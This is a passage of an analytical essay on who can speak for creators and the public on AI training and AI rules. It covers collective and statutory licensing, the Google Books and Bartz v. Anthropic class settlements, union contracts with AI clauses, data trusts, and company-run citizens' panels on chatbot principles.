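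But asking members doesn't take two years. BECS's supervisory committee approved its new contract forms on 27 October 2025, members voted five weeks later, and the 30 days for withdrawing were over by 1 January, 66 days after the committee's approval. BECS was lucky that its annual meeting fell in December. A society that had just held its assembly might have to wait most of a year for the next one, but it could still survey a random sample of members in a few weeks and offer them the actual terms of a licence.

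A society can also reserve its members' rights at once, as SACEM did, and wait for their answer only before licensing. Waiting still costs members money if developers would have paid, but societies can pursue claims for past training, and 92 percent of ALCS's respondents wanted compensation for it. An unwanted licence is harder to reverse. At BECS, for example, withdrawing later doesn't cancel it.

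## Can a body license the work of creators who never joined it?

When BECS changed its mandate, the performers affected had at least joined, and it could email them. In some countries a society can license work by people who have never heard of it, because the law extends the society's licences to them or the law itself grants permission. In the United States, lawyers can settle a lawsuit for a whole class of creators, including those who never reply. All three arrangements cover creators who do nothing, but they differ in who bargains and whether creators can get out.

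| | Extended collective licence | Statutory licence | Class-action settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who negotiates | A society and the user | Nobody negotiates permission; a society may negotiate the price | Lawyers for a few named plaintiffs and the defendant, subject to a judge's approval |
| Whom it binds | Members, and non-members with the same kind of work | Every owner of a covered work | Everyone in the class who doesn't opt out |
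| How to leave | Usually by objecting to the society | No way to leave | By opting out before a deadline |
| Who gets unclaimed money | In the EU, the society's members decide | Depends on the law and the society's rules | Depends on the settlement |

### Licences that the law extends or imposes

Under an **extended collective licence**, if a society representing 6,000 of a country's 10,000 novelists agrees on terms with an AI developer, the law applies the same terms to the other 4,000. According to *Pro-Copyright, Pro-AI* (Huss-Ekerhult and Baris, 2025), the society must usually already represent a substantial number of the copyright owners, pay outsiders on the same basis as members, and tell users who has objected. Huss-Ekerhult and Baris both work for IFRRO, the international federation of societies that license the copying of text and images, so they are explaining a system that IFRRO's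 members run. The Nordic countries developed extended collective licensing, and Norway's National Library uses such a licence to put most Norwegian books of the twentieth century online for readers in Norway.

The outsiders get equal pay but no vote, and they may want different things from the members. People who write for a living have more reason to join a society than a scientist who once wrote a monograph. Under the 2014 European directive on collecting societies, if a society can't find the owner of money it has collected within about three years, its members' assembly sets the policy for using that money. The members may then benefit from money earned by people who had no say in the policy.

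Under a **statutory licence**, the law gives users permission. Owners lose the right to refuse but keep a right to payment, which a society collects. In Switzerland, the society ProLitteris negotiates rates with users' associations for copying in schools and offices, and a federal commission must ratify those rates. France has a different arrangement for photocopying, in which owners can claim only through an approved society. That also takes the decision away from individuals, but Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training* points out that a society with such a mandate can still refuse a licence on their behalf, which nobody can do under a statutory licence.

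### Proposals for AI

Spain was the first EU country to try extended licensing for AI. Its government published a draft decree in November 2024 and withdrew it two months later, after authors' organisations strongly opposed it. The draft would have required developers to stop using an author's work within ten working days of an objection. Wolters Kluwer notes that the draft didn't explain how this would work for models already on the market, which matters because removing one book's influence from a trained model is very hard without retraining it.

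A national licence of this kind also fits awkwardly with the European exception for text and data mining. Developers can already train for free on works whose owners haven't reserved their rights, so only works with a valid reservation need a licence. If 30 of 100 authors have reserved their rights, the extended licence would cover only those 30, not the 70 who did nothing. An author who reserved their rights to refuse AI training would have to object again to stay out of the licence. If a society reserves rights for everyone, as SACEM did, the licence covers all 100, and many of those who want to refuse need to object only once, provided they know about the licence.

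Even in the Nordic countries, extended licensing is not always used for AI. Sweden's STIM, for example, launched a voluntary AI music licence in 2025. According to Wolters Kluwer, a 2025 EU Council questionnaire found that collecting societies rarely license AI training and that they preferred the extended model. Their preference is unsurprising, because the extended model would let them license far more works without recruiting anyone.

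The European Parliament was more cautious in its resolution of 10 March 2026. It asked the European Commission to help set up voluntary collective licences sector by sector, and to require developers to disclose what they train on. If a developer failed to disclose, courts would presume infringement unless the developer proved otherwise. The Parliament also wanted the EU's intellectual property office (EUIPO) to manage owners' opt-outs, which would make refusing easier for authors who now have to reserve their rights in several imperfect ways. The resolution doesn't bind the Commission, which must first review the 2019 copyright directive, a review due no earlier than June 2026. An extended licence covering the whole EU would need new legislation.

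India's plan goes furthest. In December 2025 a committee of the Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade proposed a mandatory licence, which rights holders could not refuse, for training on any work a developer had lawfully accessed. A single non-profit body made up of rights holders' organisations would collect the royalties, at rates set by a government-appointed committee, and creators outside those organisations could also claim payment. The technology industry association Nasscom dissented, preferring an exception for data mining. The department published the plan for comment, and carrying it out would require amending the Copyright Act.

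A single body would spare developers the many separate licences they need in Europe. But Indian creators could neither refuse nor move to a rival society, so how well the body represented them would depend entirely on its internal rules and the committee that sets the rates. International law may also be an obstacle, because the Berne Convention allows exceptions to copyright only in special cases that don't conflict with normal sales of a work or unreasonably harm its owner. Wolters Kluwer argues that a statutory licence broad enough to be useful to AI developers would have difficulty meeting those conditions.

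### Google Books

An American class action is a lawsuit that a few named plaintiffs bring for everyone in a similar position. If the parties settle and the judge approves, the settlement binds every member who didn't opt out. The judge must decide whether the named plaintiffs adequately represented the rest, so these cases are a rare official test of whether an intermediary represents people adequately.

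The Authors Guild and a group of publishers sued Google in 2005 over its scanning of millions of library books without permission. The parties' proposed settlement, amended in 2009, would have let Google sell access to out-of-print books unless the owner objected. Owners would have received 63 percent of the income through a new registry. An early version would have given unclaimed money to registered owners. After objections, the parties changed this so that the registry would use some of the unclaimed money to search for owners and the rest could eventually go to charities.

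Judge Denny Chin rejected the settlement in March 2011. It would have permitted future uses beyond those at issue in the lawsuit, and he thought Congress should decide what happens to books whose copyright owners can't be found. He also doubted that the named plaintiffs represented academic authors. Pamela Samuelson, a law professor at Berkeley, had objected on behalf of scholars who write mainly to be read. Many of them would have wanted old scholarship to be free online, while the named plaintiffs wanted to charge for it. About 6,800 owners had opted out, a number Chin considered very high. He suggested that many objections would disappear if the settlement covered only owners who opted in.

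The rejection protected silent authors' right to be asked, but they gained little else. In 2013 Chin ruled that Google's scanning and search service was fair use, the American exception for certain unlicensed uses, and an appeal court agreed in 2015. Google therefore owed the authors nothing for the scans, and readers did not get full access to the out-of-print books.

### Bartz v. Anthropic

Fourteen years after Chin's decision, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion plus interest to settle a lawsuit over books it had downloaded from two pirate libraries. The named plaintiffs were the thriller writer Andrea Bartz and the nonfiction authors Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson. A judge had ruled in June 2025 that training on legally acquired books was fair use but the piracy was not.

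The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) approved the deal on 20 July. Unlike the Google settlement, the deal authorises no future conduct. Class members gave up claims over past downloading and copying but kept any claims about AI outputs or about conduct from 25 August 2025 onwards.

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
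| Books in the settlement | 482,460 |
| Books with a claim, final count | 449,731 (93.2%) |
| Potential class members who were sent a notice that didn't bounce | 506,194 |
| Claimants by April 2026 | Nearly 120,000 |
| Valid opt-outs on time | 350, covering 1,802 books (0.4%) |
| Objections or comments to the court | 54 |
| First payment per book | About $2,204 |

The final count and the payment come from *Status Report* (2026) by Susman Godfrey and Lieff Cabraser, the two law firms that represented the class. The number of claimants comes from Reuters' *Thousands of authors seek share of Anthropic copyright settlement* (2026). Anthropic still owes $450 million, due by September 2027, which should bring the total to roughly $3,140 a book after the lawyers' share and before further interest.

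The lawyers told the court that the class had "voted overwhelmingly" to accept. A claim is better evidence of acceptance than silence, because the owner has to act to file one. According to the Authors Guild's *Anthropic Settlement Update*, only about 10 percent of people claim in a typical class action. But the 93 percent is a share of books, not people. If every claimant had been notified, fewer than a quarter of the people notified filed a claim.

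Large publishers probably account for much of the difference, as Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Fairness Hearing* (2026) suggests. The group, which supports authors who want wide access to their work, notes that some publishers hold rights in tens of thousands of books. Consistent with this, later claimants had more books each. On 19 March, the lawyers had 99,450 claims for 264,809 books, or 2.7 books each, according to Susman Godfrey and Lieff Cabraser's *Notice of Motion and Motion for Final Approval of Settlement* (2026). By mid-April, about 20,000 more claimants had added 175,681 books, or nearly nine each.

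What happened to an author who did nothing depended on other people. If the publisher filed a claim and the administrator had identified the author, the author would still get a share. If a co-owner opted out, the author was excluded from the settlement too. If nobody acted, the author got no payment and lost the right to sue over the piracy, according to the official Anthropic Copyright Settlement website.

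The owners of about 30,900 books were in that last position. The lawyers divide the settlement among claimed books only, so these owners' share went to the claimants rather than back to Anthropic or into a fund for finding the owners. If they had claimed too, the first payment would have been about $2,062 per book. Because they didn't, each claimed book received about $142 more, or about $64 million in total. Any balance too small to distribute would go to charity with the court's approval. The arrangement resembles the early version of the Google settlement, though here the claimants had far less to gain from it.

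### Leaving the class

The deadline for opting out was 9 February 2026. Ten requests arrived late, and the judge accepted two. One came from the Mexican novelist Laura Esquivel, who had suffered a stroke and said no Spanish translation of the notice was available. The other came from her nephew and co-author. The judge rejected the request from the entertainment lawyer Donald Passman, to whom the administrator had mailed three notices. If a lawyer with a direct interest can miss the deadline, missing it is weak evidence that anyone else consented.

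Some objectors argued that owners hadn't had enough information. Chinonto Chakanga complained that thousands of pages of court records stayed sealed until 21 January, 19 days before the deadline. The judge replied that the main rulings had been public and gave owners enough facts to decide. That seems right for the basic choice between a payment and a separate lawsuit, but few authors could have estimated what a lawsuit was worth.

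American law lets a court award up to $150,000 for each wilfully infringed work. The settlement's guaranteed $3,140 is worth about as much as a 2 percent chance of that maximum, so a confident author might reasonably opt out. The whole class couldn't have won the maximum, since 482,460 awards of $150,000 come to $72 billion. Opting out therefore makes most sense when few others do it. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* reports that roughly a third of the writers who opted out had sued by July 2026. Their results will help show whether the class settled for too little, although the writers who opted out may have had unusually strong cases.

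The judge also checked the lawyers' interest in the deal. They first asked for $300 million in fees and received about $101.6 million. Fees and expected expenses come to roughly 8 percent of the fund. GEMA's cost ratio is higher, at 14.1 percent, but GEMA has to find out every year whose music its licensees played.

### Authors against publishers

The settlement covered both authors and their publishers, who had opposite interests in dividing each payment. For trade and university press books, the claim form offered a default 50/50 split that either side could reject. The Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* says this default was meant to reflect the usual contracts. Contracts for educational books vary too much for a default, so authors and publishers had to state the split they believed was right. A court-appointed special master decides any disputes they can't resolve.

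One academic author, James Sills, told the court that Elsevier had proposed to take 88 percent of the payment for his book. He would get about $264 of the first instalment, instead of the $1,102 he would get under an even split. Authors Alliance cautions that nobody knows how typical his case is. In *Objection to Motion for Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*, Bishop (2026) argued that the money "belongs to authors". She also thought a special master who had built his career representing publishers would favour them. The judge replied that she had reviewed the special master's credentials and his statement that he had no conflicts.

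The Google Books problem seems to have returned in a milder form. The three named authors wrote the kind of books for which an even split is normal, and none wrote textbooks. The judge found the class representatives adequate and noted that nobody had objected to them. But to object, an author would have had to work out that the choice of plaintiffs affected the split, which is a lot to expect of someone deciding whether to claim $3,000.

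The settlement also pays per copyright registration, which was costly for some self-published authors. Victoria Pinder had registered more than 40 novels together, so she gets one payment, while an author who registered 40 novels separately gets 40 payments, worth about $88,000 in the first instalment. Counting registrations made the list of books much easier to verify, but an author asked beforehand would be unlikely to have chosen the rule for that reason.

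Many other authors weren't represented at all. Anthropic reportedly downloaded about seven million copies, but the class included fewer than half a million titles after the lawyers removed duplicates and books without timely American registration. Several Italian publishers objected to being left out. People outside the class got no money, but the settlement didn't sign away their rights, and they remain free to sue, as Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026) points out.

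### What can silence justify?

The strongest case for letting a body license non-members' work is that no developer can find and negotiate with the owners of millions of works one by one. Developers signed more than 79 licensing deals between March 2023 and February 2025, according to a British Film Institute study cited by Wolters Kluwer, but only well-funded companies can afford them. If the law requires individual permission, small developers may have to do without most books, and small creators may never receive an offer.

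Bartz gives a rough idea of the cost of finding owners. The lawyers set aside $18.2 million for future expenses, mostly for running the settlement. That is about $38 per listed book, which is trivial next to a $3,140 payment. But if a developer gains only £10 from each novel, as in the earlier example of partial repertoires, finding the owner costs more than the developer gains. The argument for binding non-members is therefore strongest for cheap works such as photographs and web pages, and much weaker for books at Bartz prices. Books with registrations and ISBNs are also among the easiest works to trace, and the administrator reached owners of 99.5 percent of the listed books.

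An extended licence postpones the cost of finding owners. The developer can start before they are found, but the society then has to find the non-members to pay them. If it can't, their work has been licensed without consent or payment.

The main argument against licensing non-members' work is that silence isn't consent, and evidence on defaults supports this. Only about 2 percent of Vanguard's eligible investors have chosen a voting policy, so the low withdrawal rate in Bartz, 0.4 percent of books, could reflect inertia as much as approval. Chin treated 6,800 opt-outs from a class of perhaps millions as a warning, while the Bartz judge cited 350 as a sign of support. Neither number is good evidence of what the class wanted without a survey of the people who did nothing. An ordinary AI licence would probably offer authors far less than $3,140, and they would probably get fewer letters about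 it, so their silence would be even weaker evidence of consent.

The same inertia counts against opt-in, because many people who would like to be paid won't sign up. Suppose one in four people who dislike a default act on it, roughly the share of notified people who claimed in Bartz. When ALCS asked its members about a licence for AI training, 48 percent said yes and 17 percent said no. Of 100 such authors, opt-in would leave out 36 who wanted to join, while opt-out would include about 13 who didn't. Opt-out is then better unless wrongly including someone is more than 2.8 times as bad as wrongly leaving someone out.

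That threshold is 48 divided by 17. It stays the same however many people act, provided both groups are equally likely to. Inertia affects how many people end up with the wrong outcome, and the balance of opinion determines which default is better. On ALCS's other question, to which 81 percent said yes and 5 percent no, the threshold rises to about 16. Under a statutory licence, all 17 refusers would be included with no way to leave, and the threshold for comparing it with opt-in would fall to about 2.1.

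These figures describe members of a society who answered its survey, but an extended licence matters most to people who never joined. Academic authors in the Google case show how different non-members' wishes can be from members'. A society that wants to license outsiders' work would need to survey a sample of them first, which is harder than emailing its own members but much cheaper than finding everyone.

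The harm from wrongly including an author depends largely on whether the inclusion can be undone, and training mostly can't be. Even the Bartz settlement requires Anthropic to destroy only the pirated files, and the judge said an objector's request to delete AI models went beyond the settlement. Anthropic states that it didn't train any commercially released model on those files. A threshold of 2.8 could therefore easily be too low to justify including silent authors in a training licence, though it may be enough for a look-up service that can remove a book the next day.

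## Who decides when publishers, unions or data trusts act for people?

Collecting societies license creators' work, but many AI deals bypass them because a publisher, record label or website already holds the rights and can sell them itself. Writers and actors in film and television also have unions, which bargain over AI in the same contracts that set their pay. Some researchers propose data trusts, which people would join specifically to control how their data is used. Whether a person can refuse an AI use, has a say in the terms and gets paid depends largely on where the institution gets its authority.

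### Publishers, labels and platforms

Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2026), in *The Economics of AI Training Data*, list 24 major deals from 2020 to 2025 and conclude that only 7 paid the people who created the material. Some of the biggest paid only the company. OpenAI agreed to pay News Corp more than $250 million over five years for its newspapers' content, and Google pays Reddit about $60 million a year for its users' posts.

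The figure of 7 in 24 is rough. Of the 17 other deals, nine clearly paid no creators, three have unclear terms, and the rest include a free public dataset and the purchase of a software company. One of the nine covers images from Planet Labs, whose own satellites take the pictures, so there was nobody else to pay. Among the 16 deals with a clear yes or no, 44 percent paid creators. Most of the deals that paid creators were small, though, such as one of about $5 million for unpublished videos. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas work at Open Data Labs, which builds tools for people to pool and sell their own data, so they have some interest in the conclusion.

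Paying creators is also different from asking their permission. In 2024 HarperCollins asked some non-fiction authors whether Microsoft could train AI on their books for $5,000 a title, split equally between author and publisher. Books were left out if their authors did not respond. Two large academic publishers, Taylor & Francis and Wiley, sold AI companies access to their authors' work for about $10 million and $23 million respectively, without asking the authors first. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas record no payment to Wiley's researchers and say it is unclear whether Taylor & Francis paid its authors.

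The difference comes mostly from contracts that authors signed before AI was a consideration. Trade authors usually keep their copyright and license particular rights, so HarperCollins had good reason to ask them. Academic authors often transfer the copyright itself. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues, 2026) points out that academics also can't easily take their work elsewhere, because a few publishers dominate the field and a career may depend on their journals' prestige.

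Academic authors may not want the same things as their publishers. Many write to build a reputation, which depends on readers knowing whose work they are reading. They might care more about whether an AI system names its sources than about a share of $10 million. A publisher that sells access for a flat fee has little reason to bargain for attribution. MIT Press asked its authors about their conditions for AI licensing, so consulting academics is feasible.

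Reddit's users granted the company rights over their posts by accepting its terms of service. If 100 million of them equally shared the $60 million a year that Google pays for the posts, each would get 60 cents, too little to be worth negotiating over. One person's refusal would also make no difference to Google. Reddit can therefore sell the posts with little risk that users will bargain, although a large group acting together might have some power. Journalists at the French newspaper Le Monde, who had a union behind them, won a quarter of the income from its AI deals.

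In music, "opt-in" can mean that the label chooses, not the artist. According to Interspace Music's *Every AI Music Licensing Deal in 2026 Is Opt-In* (2026), all of the 2026 generative AI licences leave a catalogue out until its rights holder agrees. Merlin, which represents independent labels with about 15 percent of the recorded music market, made such a deal with the music generator Udio in January. Merlin can register a member label's choice. BMG, which made a deal with Suno in August, can choose for its signed artists.

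Whether a label must ask its artists depends on their contracts. Suppose a label with 40 artists opts in and 15 of them would have refused. The licence includes those 15 unless their contracts let them object, so for them it is at best an opt-out scheme. Artists who release their own music through a distributor outside Merlin have the opposite problem, because nobody negotiates for them and they have no way to opt in. Interspace distributes music for independent artists, so it has a reason to emphasise this gap, but its account of who gets to choose is plausible.

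### From a union's demands to its contract

A union has a clearer mandate, since its members elect its leaders and vote on its contracts. But under American labour law it bargains for everyone in the group it represents, and an individual writer can't opt out of the contract.

The constitution of the Writers Guild of America (WGA), which represents film and television writers, requires members to approve a list of aims before the union bargains with the studios over their main contract, the Minimum Basic Agreement. In March 2026 more than 97 percent of those who voted approved a list that included expanding the contract's AI protections, according to TheWrap's *WGA Members Approve Bargaining Agenda That Addresses Pay, Health Care and AI*. The list contained no specific proposals, so the negotiators decided which additional AI protections to seek.

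The Writers Guild of America's negotiators decided to ask for money. The A.V. Club's *The WGA wants residuals for writers whose work is fed into AI* quotes John August, a co-chair of the negotiating committee, as saying that there had to be "some payment for training and AI outputs based on our work". August accepted that the studios own the copyright in the scripts. The guild was therefore asking for a share of the proceeds, and individual writers would still have had no right to refuse the use of their work.

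The demand stalled early in the talks, according to TheWrap's *The WGA-AMPTP Deal Reflects a Major Shift in Hollywood's Labor Talks*. A $1 billion deal between Disney and OpenAI had just collapsed, and the studios cited this as evidence that they were not yet making money from AI licensing. The final contract requires companies to notify the guild in writing if they license writers' work to train a commercial generative AI system. The guild can then request a discussion, including about pay, but the WGA summary lists no guaranteed payment.

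The guild did much better on health insurance, its most urgent problem. The contract should add at least $321 million to the health fund, including $280 million in new money from the studios. In return, the negotiators accepted a term of four years instead of three, according to WGA East's *2026 MBA Contract Changes FAQ*. Writers will therefore have to wait until 2030 for the next full negotiation over AI.

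WGA members ratified the contract in April by 4,282 votes to 456, or 90 percent in favour, according to WGA (2026). Of more than 11,000 members, 4,738 voted. About 9,000 had voted in 2023, after a 148-day strike, according to Broadcast's *More than 90% of writers' guild vote in favour of new contract*.

The 90 percent vote for the contract is weak evidence of what writers think of its AI clause. A writer who scores the health money at +10 and the weak AI clause at −4 would vote yes, because the total is +6. If every writer felt the same way, the contract would pass unanimously even though they all disliked the AI clause.

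The negotiators may still have represented writers faithfully, since writers may well have preferred health insurance to a payment for AI licences that hardly existed yet. Comparing a representative's decisions with members' opinions one issue at a time, as in the earlier example of a fund's five votes, would make the AI clause look like a failure even if members approved of the trade. A fairer test would be to ask members beforehand how much of one demand they would give up for another.

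### What the ballots measure

Members of SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, also ratified its main film and television contract in 2026, with over 91 percent approval, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*. SAG-AFTRA's *TV/Theatrical Update* gives the 2023 result. The union had gathered members' demands at meetings in 2025, which produced "a very long list of proposals", according to its *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026). The British performers' union Equity instead balloted members on AI alone in December 2025. Screen Daily reports that 99 percent of those who voted were prepared to refuse digital scanning on set.

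| Ballot | Turnout | Yes votes | Yes votes as a share of everyone eligible |
|---|---|---|---|
| WGA contract, 2026 | About 43% | 90% | About 39% |
| SAG-AFTRA contract, 2023 | 38% | 78% | 30% |
| SAG-AFTRA contract, 2026 | 19% | 91% | 18% |
| Equity ballot on scanning, 2025 | 75% | 99% | 74% |

SAG-AFTRA's approval rate rose between 2023 and 2026, but the share of eligible members who voted yes fell by about two-fifths. Support had not necessarily weakened, since the share voting no fell even faster, from about 8 percent to under 2 percent. Dalton (2026) reports in *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* that everyone expected the 2026 contract to pass and that a strike never seemed likely. Members who were mildly for or against the contract had little reason to vote.

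Equity's ballot is much better evidence of what performers want on AI, because it concerned one question and most of those eligible answered it. Equity also limited the ballot to about 7,700 people who had worked under the agreement in question since 2021. Sixteen days earlier, the performers' collecting society BECS had extended its mandate to AI at a meeting with a quorum of 25. But Equity's ballot was not binding, as InPublishing notes, and Equity asked whether members were willing to put pressure on producers, not which terms they would accept.

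The 2026 SAG-AFTRA contract also covers a case where individual consent doesn't help. Actors have a right to consent and payment if a producer makes a digital replica of them. But a synthetic performer is an AI-generated actor that doesn't copy any particular person, so no individual can refuse. The union therefore bargains over synthetic performers for all its members. A producer has to show that the synthetic performer adds "significant additional value", which the contract doesn't define, and the union can take unresolved disputes to an arbitrator. How strict the rule is will depend on the first few cases, which members won't vote on.

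Other Hollywood contracts followed the same pattern. In June, the Directors Guild held a vote on a contract that gives directors control over AI-generated footage, according to DGA (2026). In October, SAG-AFTRA members ratified two television animation agreements (Ray, 2026, *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts*).

Unions don't put every AI deal to a general vote, though. In January 2024 SAG-AFTRA announced an agreement with Replica Studios, an AI voice company, to let actors license digital copies of their voices for video games. The union said affected members of its voiceover community had approved the deal. Voice actor Steve Blum replied that "nobody in our community approved this", and PC Gamer's *Actors' union SAG-AFTRA announces 'ethical AI' agreement with Replica* lists seven other professionals who reacted similarly.

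Both accounts could be roughly true if the union had consulted a small group. Neither eight objectors on social media nor an approval without a published count shows what most voice actors thought. SAG-AFTRA could reply that nobody had to license their voice. That protects an actor's own voice, but a game studio that can rent a colleague's replica may not need to hire the actor who refused. Actors can have a stake in the terms even if they never sign up, which is a good reason to ballot everyone who does that kind of work.

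Most people whose work or data trains AI have no union that could hold a vote among them. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) finds that European agreements on AI cover some sectors much better than others, and that freelancers often fall outside collective bargaining. Novelists and illustrators are mostly freelancers, and American antitrust law can treat self-employed people who agree on prices as a cartel.

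### Data trusts and data unions

A **data trust** would bargain for people who don't share an employer. Sylvie Delacroix and Neil Lawrence set out the best-known version in *Bottom-up data trusts* (2019). In an ordinary legal trust, a trustee looks after property for beneficiaries and has a **fiduciary duty** to act loyally in their interests. Delacroix and Lawrence would apply this to rights over personal data, such as the European rights to obtain a copy or demand its deletion. People would pool these rights and the trustee would use them on everyone's behalf, which would make their requests harder for a company to ignore than one person's.

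They also want many trusts with different aims. One might share health records freely with medical researchers, while another might refuse any use of its members' data for commercial AI training. People would join the trust closest to their views and could switch later.

In the earlier formula for the loss from delegating, letting people choose among trusts should reduce the spread of wishes within each trust, and the fiduciary duty should reduce the trustee's bias. Neither will do so fully. Vanguard's savers can also choose among policies, but only about 2 percent of those eligible have done so. Switching trusts also can't remove data from a model that a developer has already trained.

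A trustee can be loyal to people and still ask them very little. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Participatory data stewardship* (2021) says a data steward should put the interests of people and society ahead of its own. Those interests can conflict, for example when a hospital's records would help future patients but current patients would rather keep their records private. The institute also makes stewards responsible for involving the people whom the data affects, on a scale from informing them, to consulting them, to giving them power over decisions. A trust that only informed its members would be at the bottom of this scale, however loyal it was to them.

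More recent proposals concentrate on bargaining power. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) argue in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* that information costs almost nothing to copy, so competition pushes its price towards zero, and most of the gain goes to companies that can collect and process it at scale. They want journalists, researchers, artists and ordinary users to negotiate through trusted intermediaries over payment, reporting and how developers may use the resulting models. They also want governments to clarify when such groups are safe from antitrust law.

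An intermediary needs many members to have bargaining power, because a developer can do without one small group's data. But a large membership is harder to represent faithfully. A group that includes both journalists who want high fees and researchers who would accept a citation, for example, will struggle to find terms that suit everyone. An intermediary could reduce the problem by negotiating several licences at once and letting each member choose among them, provided that each licence still covered enough people to matter to the developer.

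The table compares the arrangements, with data trusts as their proponents describe them.

| Arrangement | Can the person refuse? | Who consults them? | Are they paid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarperCollins and Microsoft | Yes | The publisher, about their own book | $2,500 a title |
| Taylor & Francis and Wiley | No | Nobody | Unclear at the first, no at the second |
| Reddit and Google | Only by not posting | Nobody | No |
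| Label in an opt-in music deal | Depends on the recording contract | Depends on the label | Depends on the recording contract |
| WGA, on training | No | The guild, on its aims and the whole contract | No guarantee |
| SAG-AFTRA, on digital replicas | Yes | The union, on the whole contract | Yes |
| Data trust | By leaving or switching | Depends on the trust's rules | Depends on the trust's terms |

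These proposals have had little testing in practice. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas describe collective bargaining by data unions as nascent, and none of the sellers in their list of deals appears to be a trust, cooperative or union run by the people whose data it sells. Cooperatives do operate for narrower purposes. MIDATA, in Switzerland, lets people keep their health data in an account and decide whether each research project may use it. This suggests that an intermediary can ask people individually when requests are few. It provides little evidence about negotiating a price with an AI developer or representing members who don't reply.

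Even a large membership would mainly show that joining a data trust was easy or attractive, as Reddit's does. Testing whether the trust followed its members' wishes would require comparing its decisions on offers with those a random sample of members would have made on the same offers.

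## Can citizens' panels, or AI models that simulate citizens, speak for the public?

Unions and collecting societies can ask their members what they want, but the public has no members. Organisers who want to speak for the public instead question a few dozen or a few hundred people who resemble the wider population, and assume that everyone else would have given similar answers. A composer who dislikes GEMA's AI policy can at least try to withdraw some rights, but a citizen who dislikes a panel's conclusions has no similar way to opt out.

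A common method in the AI cases is **deliberative polling**, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the late 1980s. A sample of people answer a survey, read a briefing, discuss it in small groups, question experts and then answer the survey again. As *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* explains, people who volunteer their opinions are likely to be unrepresentative, and ordinary polls miss the judgments people would reach after thinking. Deliberative polling aims to show what the whole public would think under good conditions. That is almost the same as the test of faithful representation, which is what people would choose if they were informed.

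### The main exercises

In 2023 Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans what principles a chatbot should follow. They answered on Polis, a website where people write short statements and vote on one another's. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes how the researchers turned the results into a "constitution", a written list of principles, and trained a model to follow it. According to *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025), this was a research model, but Anthropic used one of the public's principles to train a model it released.

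Meta has held a series of Community Forums, most of them with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) covers the best documented one, held in October 2023. Over a weekend, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed 38 proposals about chatbots, such as whether a chatbot should use someone's past conversations without telling them. Software ran the video discussions, managed the speaking queue and prompted quiet participants. A year later, nearly 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey discussed how proactive and personal AI agents should be, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025).

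Five other companies, including Microsoft and PayPal, joined Meta for a forum on AI agents in November 2025. Stanford FSI's *People Shaping AI* reports that the 503 participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance. They were more open to these uses with safeguards, such as users approving an action before the agent completes it. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that helped vet the briefing materials, also ran a round of its Global Dialogues on agents. The project's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* describes its aim as finding out how much people would trust agents.

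OpenAI used a different method for its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each saw 5 to 20 prompts and ranked four possible answers to each one, rather than discussing principles. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers according to the Spec. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that people agreed with this ranking about 80 percent of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

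In November 2025, the AI centre at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, held a citizens' assembly on AI. It brought together 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland for four days, and they wrote 20 proposals. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the process in detail.

| Exercise | Participants | Selection | Who chose the questions | Effect on decisions |
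|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | About 1,000 | Roughly representative sample of Americans | Anthropic chose the topic, participants wrote the statements | One clause in a released model |
| Meta, 2023 | 1,545 | Volunteers from online survey panels in four countries | The organisers | Advice to Meta |
| Meta, 2024 | Nearly 900 | Separate samples in five countries | The organisers | Advice to Meta |
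| OpenAI, 2025 | About 1,000 | English readers in 19 countries | OpenAI | Some changes to the Spec after internal review |
| Six companies, 2025 | 503 | Samples from the United States and India | The organisers | Advice to the companies |
| EPFL, 2025 | 40 | Random letters, then a draw among volunteers | Participants | Advice to anyone interested |

### Who set the agenda

Participants in Meta's 2023 forum could question the experts, but they rated proposals that others had written. An advisory committee vetted the briefing materials, and each proposal came with arguments for and against. These steps protect people from one-sided information, but they don't help someone whose main concern isn't among the proposals. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) lists the 2025 forum's guiding questions as how people should use AI agents and where users see the most value in them. Someone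 who thought companies shouldn't release agents yet would have had to raise that view under one of those questions.

OpenAI had even more control, because it selected the prompts and generated the possible answers. It acknowledges that this shaped the feedback, and that people judged each answer without weighing one principle against another. For example, someone might approve of a permissive answer about erotica without considering children's safety.

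The Swiss assembly shows that people who choose the issues themselves may raise ones that would not fit into a discussion of how a chatbot should talk to its users. Its participants proposed a tax on AI providers that cause lasting job losses. They also wanted authors to be able to refuse to let AI use their work, which is the question collecting societies have struggled with.

Even there, the organiser chose who informed the participants. An EPFL professor gave presentations on both of the first two days, and one of the final proposals asks for lasting public funding for AI research, naming EPFL as an example. That proposal may reflect what people already thought. In a survey before the assembly, 57 percent of respondents trusted universities to develop AI responsibly, while 10 percent trusted technology companies. Participants also rated EPFL's neutrality 9.8 out of 11. But people who have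 heard only one selection of experts can't easily notice what was missing, so an outside body should probably choose the speakers.

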